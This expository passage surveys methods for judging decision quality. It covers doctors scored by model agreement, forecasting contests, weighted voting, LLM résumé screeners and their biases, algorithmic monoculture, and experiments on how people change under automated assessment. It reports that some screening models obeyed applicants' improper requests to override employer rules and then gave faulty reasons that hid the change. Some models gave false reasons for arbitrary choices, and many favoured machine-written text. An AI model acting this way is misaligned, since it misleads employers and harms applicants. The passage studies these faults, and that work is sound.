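To assess one doctor, the method applies the other 19 models to her patients. Each model gives a probability that the patient has the disease, and the answer with the highest total probability becomes the group's answer. The doctor's quality score is the share of her decisions that match the group's, with more weight on cases where the group is confident:

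quality score = total confidence where she agrees / total confidence in all her cases

If the group's confidence in four cases is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and she disagrees only on the last, her score is 2.4/3.0, or 0.80.

The score is not yet an estimate of accuracy, because the group makes mistakes too. Suppose the group is right with probability p and the doctor with probability q, and their errors are independent. Ignoring the confidence weights, they agree with probability

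pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

If the group is right 70% of the time, a perfect doctor agrees with it only 70% of the time, and a doctor who is right 60% of the time agrees with it 54% of the time. Agreement rises in a straight line with accuracy, so an assessor who can find that line can work out a doctor's accuracy from how often the doctor agrees with the group.

Dong and colleagues estimate it using simulated doctors. They pool the 100 cases with known answers and flip some of the answers at random, which produces a simulated doctor whose accuracy they know exactly. They create 101 of these, with accuracies from 50% to 100%, calculate a quality score for each and fit a line through the results. They do this ten times with different flips and average the estimates.

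The last step compares this estimate with the plain success rate, the share of a doctor's five known cases that she got right. The method tests both on more imaginary doctors. If one is more accurate by more than a percentage point, the method uses it for every doctor. Otherwise, it uses a weighted average of the two.

### How accurate the estimates were

Most of the tests used simulated workers. Dong and colleagues took about 30,000 tax audits, 25,000 film reviews and a collection of spam and genuine emails, all with known answers. They divided each set at random among 20 simulated workers and flipped enough answers to make the workers right between 61% and 80% of the time. They also paid 40 real people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge 200 food reviews each as positive or negative.

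The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true accuracies when the assessor knew 5, 30 or 100 answers per worker.

| Data | Method, 5 | Plain rate, 5 | Method, 30 | Plain rate, 30 | Method, 100 | Plain rate, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax audits | 4.1 | 14.2 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Film reviews | 2.3 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Spam | 1.6 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
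| Real workers | 6.0 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With five known answers, the plain rate can only be a multiple of 20%, so it is easy to improve on. With 100, the method does no better than the plain rate on the tax audits or the real workers, because by then it relies on that rate. For the real workers, the difference between the two was already too small to be statistically significant with 25 answers.

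The test on real workers is more convincing, but the method's advantage there is smaller. With five known answers per worker, a single model trained only on the 200 pooled answers had an average error of 6.2 points, almost the same as the full method. Dong and colleagues point out that 200 decisions per person is little data for training a model, and that most experts have longer records. The journal version, *A Machine Learning Framework for Assessing Experts' Decision Quality* (2025), uses more than one set of real workers' decisions and again finds the method better than the alternatives.

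The 2021 comparison does not test the method against simply giving everyone the same score. The simulated workers' accuracies are evenly spaced across 20 points, so rating them all at the group's average would produce an average error of 5.0 points. With five known answers per worker on the tax audits, the method did better than this for the workers in the table. But for a second group, who were right 76% to 95% of the time, it did worse, with an error of 6.2. Even if the assessor had to estimate the group's average from the 100 pooled answers, the error from giving everyone that score would be only about 5.6. The method easily does better than a uniform score on film reviews and spam, where a model can predict the right answer well. It does less well on the audits because a firm's recorded details are a poor guide to whether it underreported its sales. Many expert decisions are probably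 more like the audits in this respect.

### How the better doctor can score lower

The method assumes that different experts face the same mix of cases. These tests met that assumption by giving every worker a random share, but real organisations rarely assign cases at random. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) note in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that which doctor a patient sees depends on location, insurance and work schedules. Staff who answer a child abuse hotline at night or at weekends may also take very different calls from those their colleagues take.

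Suppose Ella is a better doctor than Finn with both easy and hard cases, but sees more of the hard ones because colleagues refer them to her.

| | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | All cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella | 19 of 20 (95%) | 56 of 80 (70%) | 75% |
| Finn | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84% |

Finn has the higher success rate even if a panel checks every case. The quality score makes matters worse. Suppose the other doctors' models are right in 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, their confidence matches those figures, and everyone's errors are independent. Ella would then score 0.65 and Finn 0.81, because on hard cases she more often disagrees with models that are wrong. The hospital could compare the doctors on easy and hard cases separately, but only if its records show which cases were hard.

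Dong and colleagues tested one form of difficulty by making every worker 20 percentage points more likely to err on up to a tenth of the cases, and the results barely changed. But each worker still received about the same share of difficult cases, so the test doesn't cover Ella's situation.

A good doctor may also act on facts that the record omits. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 10 of them have pneumonia. Finn follows the record, calls them all healthy, and is right 90 times. The models see only the record and make the same 100 calls as Finn. Ella listens to each patient's breathing. She correctly identifies eight of the ten cases and raises two false alarms, so she is right 96 times. But she disagrees with the models ten times, so her quality score is lower than Finn's.

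Calibration doesn't correct this error. The imaginary doctors make random mistakes and know only what is in the record, so the line that converts scores into accuracies counts Ella's disagreements as mistakes. The final step also relies on imaginary doctors, so it could select the wrong estimate with high confidence. Geva and Saar-Tsechansky acknowledge that the data may lack some of the information experts used. The only sure way to find out that Ella is right is to establish the correct answers in more of her cases.

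Agreement can also reflect a shared mistake. If most doctors at a hospital wrongly dismiss a certain symptom, models trained on their decisions will give it too little weight, and the one doctor who takes it seriously will score badly. De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement for a different purpose, to improve a model that helps hotline staff decide which reports to investigate. The existing model predicted whether a child would be removed from home, which misses children whom a less drastic intervention could help. They trained a second model on the staff's decisions and checked whether each of its predictions depended on many people's past choices or only a few. They found cases that staff consistently treated as high risk but the existing model did not score as high risk. They also warn that such consistency may come from shared bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

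### Skill and the threshold for raising an alarm

Equally skilled experts may make different decisions because they weigh mistakes differently. Suppose three radiologists each read 1,000 chest X-rays, and 100 of the patients have pneumonia. Each radiologist judges how suspicious an X-ray looks and diagnoses pneumonia when the suspicion passes a threshold. These judgments of suspicion follow one bell curve for sick patients and another for healthy patients, and the two curves are further apart for a more skilled radiologist.

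| Radiologist | False alarms | Missed cases | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, high threshold | 143 | 16 | 84% |
| Skilled, low threshold | 278 | 7 | 72% |
| Less skilled, low threshold | 278 | 31 | 69% |

The second radiologist has a success rate close to the third's, though she misses less than a quarter as many cases. If a missed case does more than about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm, she is the best of the three. A single accuracy figure gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, though few hospitals would consider them equally bad.

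The table also suggests how to separate skill from thresholds. If radiologists see similar patients and differ only in their thresholds, those who diagnose pneumonia more often should miss fewer cases. If they miss more, they must be less skilled. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu applied this to American veterans' hospitals, where X-rays were assigned to radiologists almost at random. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases, so thresholds alone couldn't explain the differences. The researchers concluded that less skilled radiologists sensibly use a lower threshold, because they know they might overlook something and a missed case is worse than a false alarm. Ordering them to diagnose as rarely as their best colleagues would make them miss even more.

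Doctors see different patients, which complicates comparisons between them. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* therefore divides the variation in how often doctors order scans into two parts. One part arises because some doctors' patients benefit more from scans, and the other because some doctors are more willing to scan any given patient.

How often a doctor intervenes is a poor measure of how well she chooses which patients to treat. Two surgeons may operate on the same proportion of patients even if one picks those who need surgery and the other picks almost at random. Currie and Macleod (2018) found that patients have better health outcomes when their doctors' decisions respond more to information about their condition. They distinguish this diagnostic skill from skill at performing procedures, so a surgeon with excellent technique may still operate on the wrong people.

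### Choosing the best forecaster from a short record

Forecasting contests avoid several of these problems because everyone answers the same questions and the outcomes become known. Luck still matters a great deal. Suppose every event in a contest has a 70% chance of happening. Gita correctly forecasts 70% each time, while Hugo is overconfident and forecasts 90%. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Gita's penalty is 0.09 when an event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, while Hugo's is 0.01 when it happens and 0.81 when it doesn't.

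Hugo has a 70% chance of being ahead after one question, 31% after 11 independent questions, and 7% after 51. A large contest may have hundreds of weak forecasters who err in different directions, and one of them can easily beat Gita by chance. Forecasters who care only about winning also have a reason to exaggerate, since an extreme forecast can raise their chance of coming first even if it worsens their expected score.

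Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC* ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), propose scoring forecasters against something less noisy than the outcome. For each forecaster and question, their method finds the other forecasters who were most accurate on the remaining questions, averages their forecasts for this one, and scores the forecaster by the distance from that average. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who forecast 6% gets a very bad score under the usual rule but a good one under WOMAC.

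The researchers tested this on two past contests, one with 1,683 people and 50 questions and the other with 304 people and 58 questions. They repeatedly scored people on between 5 and 40 questions and compared those scores with the same people's accuracy on ten other questions. In both contests, the WOMAC scores predicted later accuracy better than the usual scores did. Old data can't show whether the method would also stop people from exaggerating, because the forecasters didn't know about the method.

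WOMAC has the same weakness as the doctors' quality score. A forecaster who knows something the best of the others don't will depart from their average and lose points for it. In these contests the reduction in luck evidently mattered more than this weakness, since the researchers checked the later forecasts against real events. That may be because the forecasters had access to much the same public information, unlike doctors who examine different patients.

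### Giving accurate people more votes

A 2012 proposal called histocracy would use records of past decisions to distribute power. In its main example, a charity's board votes on grant applications and later decides which votes were right. One member has been right 331 times and wrong 59 times, and another right 213 times and wrong 110 times. The proposal would give the first member's vote about 1.75 times the weight of the second's. If voters err independently and either answer is equally likely in advance, the best weight for someone with accuracy c is

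weight = log(c / (1 − c))

which makes the first vote worth 2.6 times the second.

Critics replied that members could build up voting weight on easy votes and use it on votes where they have a personal stake. Suppose a member votes on 90 obvious applications and 10 difficult ones, and gets all the obvious ones and six of the difficult ones right. Her record is 96%, so her weight is 3.18. Three colleagues vote only on difficult applications and are right 70% of the time, which gives each a weight of 0.85. On a difficult application she can outvote all three together, though each of them is more likely to be right. One suggested remedy was to limit how much more one vote could count than another, but a limit of ten to one wouldn't affect this case. Giving extra credit for being right when most others were wrong would work better, because obvious votes would then add little to a member's weight.

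Other critics noted that an approved project always affects members' records, while a rejected one often leaves no outcome to judge. Members would therefore have a reason to reject unusual proposals. Members who won a vote could also use their majority to declare afterwards that they had been right. In a team that carries out its own decisions, people who opposed a plan would benefit if it failed.

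The author recommended that organisations start with a non-binding trial. One respondent pointed out that such a trial would reveal little about manipulation, because nobody gains much by manipulating a vote that has no effect.

### Testing decisions directly

An assessor can avoid most of these difficulties by giving everyone the same decisions, with all the relevant information and a known best answer. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) do this in *Economic Decision-Making Skill Predicts Income in Two Countries*, with a task they call the Assignment Game. Participants act as managers who assign three or four fictional workers to the same number of jobs. They first see how much each worker produced at each job on several days, and must work out who is good at what.

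The best assignment of workers to jobs is often not the obvious one. Suppose one worker produces 10 units on average at job A and 8 at job B, and another produces 9 at A and 3 at B. Giving the first worker her best job yields 13 units in total, while swapping the two yields 17. The game scores participants on the workers' average output, so participants don't lose points when a worker happens to produce less than usual.

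The researchers tested 1,008 full-time workers in the United States and 2,297 employed people in Denmark. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the game earned 8% more in the United States and 6% more in Denmark. In the American sample, the association held after the researchers controlled for IQ, numeracy, education and occupation. In jobs that involve the most decisions, the difference in earnings was 10% in the United States and 7% in Denmark, while in jobs that involve few decisions the score had no relationship with income. One would expect this pattern if the game measures something that employers value in decision-makers.

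Income is itself a proxy, and high earners may differ in other ways that the study didn't measure. Only 6.5% of the Danes whom the researchers invited took part. The game also covers only one narrow kind of decision, made in seconds with little at stake. An employer that used it for hiring could expect applicants to practise, and a short version is already online.

A hospital could build a similar test from X-rays with established diagnoses. All its radiologists would read the same X-rays, so neither referrals nor private information could distort the comparison. But a radiologist who knows she is taking a test may look more carefully than she does at the end of a night shift, and the test would leave out whatever she learns from talking to patients or their doctors.

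## Controlled tests of automated scorers

An outsider who can't find out how well the people a system selects do their jobs can still test the system on cases with a known answer. Suppose a job advertisement asks for experience with customers, good written English and a second language. A tester writes a résumé that has all three, then makes a copy without the second language. Nobody knows how well either imaginary applicant would do the job, but the first meets one more requirement and is otherwise identical, so a sound screener should rate it higher. The tester then makes a copy of the original that changes only the name, which the screener should rate the same as the original.

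Tests on real records have a weaker standard of correctness. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared general-purpose large language models with a product from their own company, Eightfold, on about 10,000 real applications. Given one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the best language models ranked the successful one higher about 77% of the time, and Eightfold's product 85% of the time. But "successful" meant that the employer had advanced the applicant, for example to an on-site interview or an offer. The comparison therefore measures agreement with recruiters' earlier decisions, and Eightfold had trained its product on hiring data.

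### Résumés with a known order

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built test résumés from 186 job descriptions, mostly for technology companies. For each job, a language model listed the required and preferred qualifications and wrote a basic résumé with exactly the required ones. The researchers then had it create weaker candidates by removing one to three required qualifications, or stronger ones by adding one to three preferred qualifications. For pairs of equally qualified candidates, they reworded a résumé and gave the two versions different signs of race or gender, such as a name or an award from a professional association. The screener could choose either candidate or abstain.

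They measured two kinds of validity:

criterion validity = unequal pairs where the screener picks the better candidate / all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs where the screener abstains / all equal pairs

The first two columns of results in the table cover résumés that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. Most models did slightly worse on those than on the ones Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.

| Model | Better candidate picked, one qualification apart | Better candidate picked, three apart | Ties recognised, software engineers | Ties recognised, nurse practitioners |
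|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74% | 96% | 37% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73% | 95% | 75% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66% | 91% | 90% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 73% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 86% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% | 96% | 99% |

Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs. Neither this rate nor the share of ties recognised is very informative alone, because a screener that always abstained would recognise every tie and never pick a better candidate. Llama 3.3 70B tended towards abstaining, recognising nearly every tie but also abstaining on about half of the pairs that differed by one qualification.

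For most models, the great majority of errors on unequal pairs were abstentions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the weaker candidate in only about three pairs in 1,000. Abstentions would do little harm to an employer that passes them to a recruiter, but many systems have to produce a ranking. When the researchers made the models choose between equal candidates, white men tended to fare worst, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Some models gave a false reason for an arbitrary choice, such as "better formatting" when both résumés had similar formatting.

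Some of the recorded errors are debatable. In one pair, the stronger résumé differed only by a sentence professing "technical curiosity and passion" for the field, and six of the nine models rated the pair a tie, as many recruiters would. In another, the added qualification was a degree "or equivalent practical experience", and the applicant without a degree may already have had that experience.

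All nine models date from 2024 and 2025. Larger and newer models generally did better on this test, so the stronger ones now in use would probably beat most of these figures. But real applications are harder. When Castleman and colleagues built software engineering pairs from real résumés posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by an average of nine percentage points.

### The form of the question

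The same model can pass or fail a test depending on what the employer asks it for. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026), an audit, used the same method to make 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, including posts in law, medicine and teaching. It tested four models whose weights anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model judged every résumé 20 times.

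Removing three of a candidate's required qualifications lowered every model's average score out of 100 in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. Yes-or-no decisions were much less sensitive. DeepSeek shortlisted the weakened candidate less often in 12 jobs, GPT-OSS in 11, MiniMax in five and Nemotron in only two. For one software job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the candidate every time. An employer who asks for a score must choose a cutoff, and a cutoff that suits one model may not suit another. The score that best separated a model's own acceptances from its rejections ranged from 53 for MiniMax to 73 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS.

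When comparing two résumés side by side, all four models picked the stronger candidate more often if that candidate's résumé came second. When it came first, DeepSeek and Nemotron picked the stronger candidate less than half the time. An employer could run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, though this would double the number of comparisons.

Surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes made no statistically significant difference to scores. Names associated with American racial and ethnic groups also made no significant difference for three models, but they produced 29 significant differences in Nemotron's scores. Nemotron gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The audit's summary nevertheless reports little or no bias in any of the models.

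Roy and colleagues also tested whether the models kept to the employer's screening rules. Without safeguards, the models often followed requests from people who had no authority to change those rules, including applicants. Clearer permissions and a firm separation between the employer's instructions and the applicant's text helped a great deal, though more for some models than others. In all 93 cases where an improper request reversed a decision, the model's stated reasons also had new faults. A recruiter who read only those reasons could therefore miss that the request had reversed the decision.

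### Why a perfect result would not be enough

Castleman and colleagues describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient for validity. A screener is plainly faulty if it prefers the worse of two otherwise identical candidates, but it may still choose poor workers even if it always prefers the better one.

One reason is that when two real applicants differ, each usually has something the other lacks. If one has a second language and the other has managed a team, the test has no correct answer for the pair, because neither résumé contains everything in the other. The choice depends on how much each qualification matters for the job, and a screener can weigh qualifications wrongly and still pass every constructed test.

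The advertisement may also list requirements that are poor predictors of job performance. Years of experience hardly predict it, according to the revised estimates given earlier, so a screener that always favours the applicant with an extra year of experience would do well on this test but hire people hardly better than average.

Even the intended ranking of the résumés is not fully certain. Roy and colleagues asked specialists to compare pairs of the study's résumés, with the edited passages highlighted, and about 80% of the 186 judgements agreed with the intended order. Tests on fixed résumés also can't show how applicants behave once they know that a machine will assess them. Finding out whether the screener picks good workers requires following up the people hired, as some studies of machine-run interviews try to do.

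### Whether models favour their own writing

Many applicants now use language models to write their applications, so a screener may be judging text that it could have written itself. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés from before such tools were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the applicant's. The models saw only the two summaries. The measure of bias was

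self-preference = chance of choosing its own − chance of choosing the other

After statistical adjustment for writing quality, the figure was between 67% and 82% for the larger models. A figure of 82% means the model chooses its own version 91% of the time and the human one 9%. Three of the models also consistently preferred their own version where human judges thought the applicant's was better.

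Most of this bias seems to be toward machine writing in general. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, their adjusted preference for their own was much weaker and sometimes reversed. GPT-4o had the strongest bias against human summaries but preferred DeepSeek-V3's writing to its own. Applicants who write without help therefore lose the most, whichever model the employer uses. In simulations with ten résumés and four interview places, candidates who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than those who wrote their own summaries.

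Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore who or what had written the text cut the figure from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Having two much smaller models vote alongside GPT-4o cut its figure from 82% to 30%. Two coin flips in place of the small models would have cut it to 41%, so most of that drop didn't depend on the small models' judgment. A less biased panel can also be worse at identifying good candidates, and the experiment didn't measure whether this one was better.

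The effect is much smaller in newer models with fuller information. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 pairs of real CVs and real jobs, then had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, the most popular model's letters gained 0.45 points on average and the least popular model's lost 0.53. When the screeners also saw the CV, the largest gain fell to 0.12. With the CV included, the strongest preference any model showed for its own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. By comparison, when the screeners scored CVs alone, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher on average than moderately matched ones.

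Small differences can still matter near a cutoff. When all the candidates for a job used the same model, adding the letters pushed about two of the 25 stronger candidates out of the top 25. In the worst case, the stronger candidates used a small free model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. The letters then pushed out about 1.8 more of the stronger candidates than when everyone used the laptop model. The results suggest that the style of one paragraph would affect a screener's scores less if the screener had the whole application. They don't overturn the earlier finding about human writing, because Pagan and colleagues included no letters written by people.

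### Essays and other written answers

Researchers tested automated essay graders long before language models were in common use. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns a few keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Commercial grading software gave its essays high marks. Such software relied heavily on measurable features, such as length and unusual vocabulary. These features tend to go with good writing when people are trying to make sense, but the BABEL essays had them too.

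A language model is probably much harder to fool with gibberish, but it may still reward some of the same features. A cover letter is a short persuasive essay, and Pagan and colleagues analysed which features went with higher scores when screeners saw only the letter. All nine screeners gave higher scores to longer letters and longer words. Similarity between the letter's content and the job advertisement had by far the strongest association with scores. That similarity is partly a sign of relevance, but an applicant can also increase it by echoing the employer's phrases. These are correlations, so they don't prove that padding a letter would raise its score. A controlled test could settle that by adding empty sentences to some letters and replacing sound arguments with unsound ones in others.

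Graders can also mark a wrong answer as right because they would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) showed this by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Weaker models got too much credit, because the errors they shared with the grading model matched the key, and stronger models got too little. A pupil who knows more than the grader could lose marks in the same way.

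### When many employers share the same errors

If models make the same mistakes, an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four answer choices each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some agreement would occur anyway because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, but the overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Buying from a different supplier therefore gives less protection against shared mistakes than one might expect.

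The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for each of 30 jobs, and simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If n employers judge independently, the share of applicants who get no interview is

0.75ⁿ

If 20 employers each reject 75% of applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants get no interview. If all 20 use the same model with the same job description, 75% get none. When the employers used a mixture of models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job.

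A shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the ones it replaces. Suppose two employers share an algorithm that overlooks a strong applicant 10% of the time, while two separate, worse algorithms would each overlook her 20% of the time. If the separate algorithms make independent errors, both overlook her only 4% of the time. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves that, under some conditions, a shared algorithm lowers the average quality of employers' decisions even though it is more accurate case by case.

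*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that giving more people an interview with a human recruiter achieves little unless it changes who is eventually hired. Kim and colleagues' other simulations support part of this objection. With 60 applicants and 30 jobs, a shared model leaves as many people without work as a mixture does. Under a shared model, the people who are hired are more likely to get an employer they like, because they have more offers to choose from. People who can send only a few applications also lose less ground to those who send many. For employers, using one randomly chosen model gave the worst results of the language-model arrangements, and using the latest model from each developer gave the best, despite the overlap in errors. The main harm from sharing is therefore that the same people may lose out each time they look for work, perhaps because of a mistake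 unrelated to their ability.

Models can agree because they share a fault or because they all judge well. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tried to separate these two causes. They tested ten open models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that makes a raw text predictor follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two candidates for the same job, and a candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other one more than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. Better judgement can raise this share, since ten perfect judges would all reject the worse candidate in every pair, excluding 50% of candidates. It probably explains much of the rise here, because the models' choices also became more closely related to skills, degrees and past jobs.

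To test for age bias, Bone and colleagues changed a candidate's graduation year and kept the other qualifications the same. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones, and eight of the ten were less favourable to older candidates than before. Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators compare bias across employers, because a firm that tests only its own model can't tell whether the applicants it turns away would fare any better elsewhere.

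## Experiments on how people change under automated assessment

To study how people react to the system that scores them, researchers need real participants, because invented applicants can't react. They tell some participants that a machine will assess them and others that a person will, or they pay participants according to a scoring rule and watch what they do.

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of them recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them, a shift the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

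### Imagined applications and real ones

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictional college. About half, chosen at random, read that an AI would assess how they approached an unspecified task, and the rest read that a person would. Those who expected an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82) than those who expected a person. A study of 1,166 people, chosen to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, found a similar shift, which was stronger among younger people.

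Another study included a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. Their analytical ratings averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. So people adjust their answers for human assessors too, but less than half as much as they do for an AI. At least four days later, 1,138 participants answered again with a newly assigned assessor. Those who switched between a human and an AI averaged 6.00 when they expected the AI and 5.52 when they expected the human, regardless of which came first. This suggests that they changed how they described themselves rather than how they thought.

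If an employer accepted only people with an average above 6, 27% of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The job was imaginary, and that figure probably overstates the effect of the assessor, because people rarely give identical answers twice and some would have crossed 6 even with the same assessor.

Evidence from real applications also suggests this, but the effects are small. Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical event planner jobs on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and said that an AI would assess applications for one and a person would assess applications for the other. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 for the job with the AI assessor and 4.02 for the job with the human assessor, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The researchers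 also couldn't guarantee random assignment, and most of the freelancers they invited didn't apply, so the two jobs may have attracted different people.

In a larger study, 1,789 people had the chance to join a real research pool. Applicants ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they all come first, 26 if they all come last and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. The type of assessor explained only about 1% of the variation in these rankings.

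Many employers say that an AI screens applicants but a person makes the final decision. When Goergen and colleagues tested this arrangement, the median was 19, compared with 18 for AI alone and 20 for a human alone. The way an employer presents the AI may also matter. Goergen and colleagues cite research by Suen and Hung on video interviews, in which the choice of AI interface and the mix of AI and human interviewers could increase or decrease faking.

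### A false belief about a secret rule

Participants in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues assumed, without being told, that the AI preferred analytical people. In the college study, they rated the AI's emphasis on analytical qualities at 5.79 out of 7 and the human assessor's at 4.19.

To test whether this belief caused the shift, the researchers asked one group to write down reasons why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong before ranking their qualities. Their median was 20, the same as for people who expected a human, compared with 18 for people who expected an algorithm and didn't do this exercise. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group in the instructions that it was a mistake to think algorithms can't process emotions. This group presented themselves as even less analytical than people who expected a human. The writing exercise made many people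 quit, 196 in the first experiment compared with 27 and 28 in the other groups, so those who stayed may have been unusual. But the reversal in the second experiment is what we would expect if the belief drives the effect.

Keeping a rule secret therefore doesn't stop people from responding to it, because they respond to what they think it is. In the theory of strategic classification, people usually know the rule. If an applicant only has a guess, let w be the real weight on an input, b the weight she believes it has and c the cost of changing it. She changes the input by b/c, so

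change in her score = w × b / c

Suppose a counselling service gives analytical self-ratings a weight of −0.5 because it wants intuitive staff. If c is 0.1, an applicant who believes the weight is +0.5 raises her rating by 5 points and loses 2.5 points on her score. An equally suited applicant without that belief loses nothing. Adding the same amount to every score wouldn't remove this difference.

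### Paying people in Nairobi to influence an app

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested whether a scoring rule can account for manipulation in advance. Lenders in Kenya use data on how people use their phones to decide who gets small loans. One fraudster worked out a lender's rules with 30 SIM cards and took $30,000 in a day. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded similar data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid cash rewards instead.

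In some weeks, everyone received the same payment however they used their phone, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the app paid people for a single behaviour, such as receiving calls, at a rate that varied at random. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Sending texts was the easiest to change. They estimated that a reward of one US cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra outgoing calls. Changing behaviour was about twice as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for someone at the 10th.

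They then compared two kinds of rule for predicting people's characteristics from their phone use. The ordinary rule assumes that behaviour stays the same. The robust rule chooses its weights to predict well after people have responded. With a single behaviour x, a weight w and a constant a, it minimises the average of

(target − a − w × (x + w/c))²

where w/c is the expected manipulation. To predict income, for example, the ordinary rule relied on calls made, texts sent and texts received. The robust rule cut the weight on texts sent by almost three-quarters and replaced texts received with evening texts, which are a little harder to manipulate.

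In the final stage, participants received messages such as one offering up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a high income. Some also saw the exact rule and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table shows how far payments typically were from what each person's real characteristics called for, across eight characteristics.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
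|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than that of the secret ordinary rule, and 11% lower than that of the disclosed ordinary rule. With both rules secret, the difference between their errors was small enough to be due to chance.

Participants also guessed wrongly about the secret rules. Across all the rules, only 39% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when the rule was secret, compared with 75% when participants could see it. However, most of the individual estimates were imprecise, and the wrong guesses seem to have done little harm to accuracy.

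The benefit of the robust rule varied with what it was predicting. For income, disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error only from $3.55 to $3.68, and the difference between the two disclosed rules wasn't statistically significant. Most of the overall benefit must therefore have come from other characteristics, such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week. A robust rule can protect a score's existing accuracy but can't make a weak predictor strong, and phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income to begin with.

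People also manipulated the ordinary rule much less than the researchers' model predicted. The model predicted that the rule's error after disclosure would be $7.78, but it was $4.64. The prediction for the robust rule was close. People may have manipulated the ordinary rule so little because the reward for each action was tiny. In their 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues give an example of a disclosed rule that added 5 shillings for every ten calls and subtracted 1 for every ten texts, so an extra call earned about half a cent.

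Measuring the costs took months of paid trials, which few employers or lenders would run. The researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs, but in simulations they still improved the income rule noticeably. They made almost no difference to a rule for predicting intelligence.

### Applicants who write with ChatGPT

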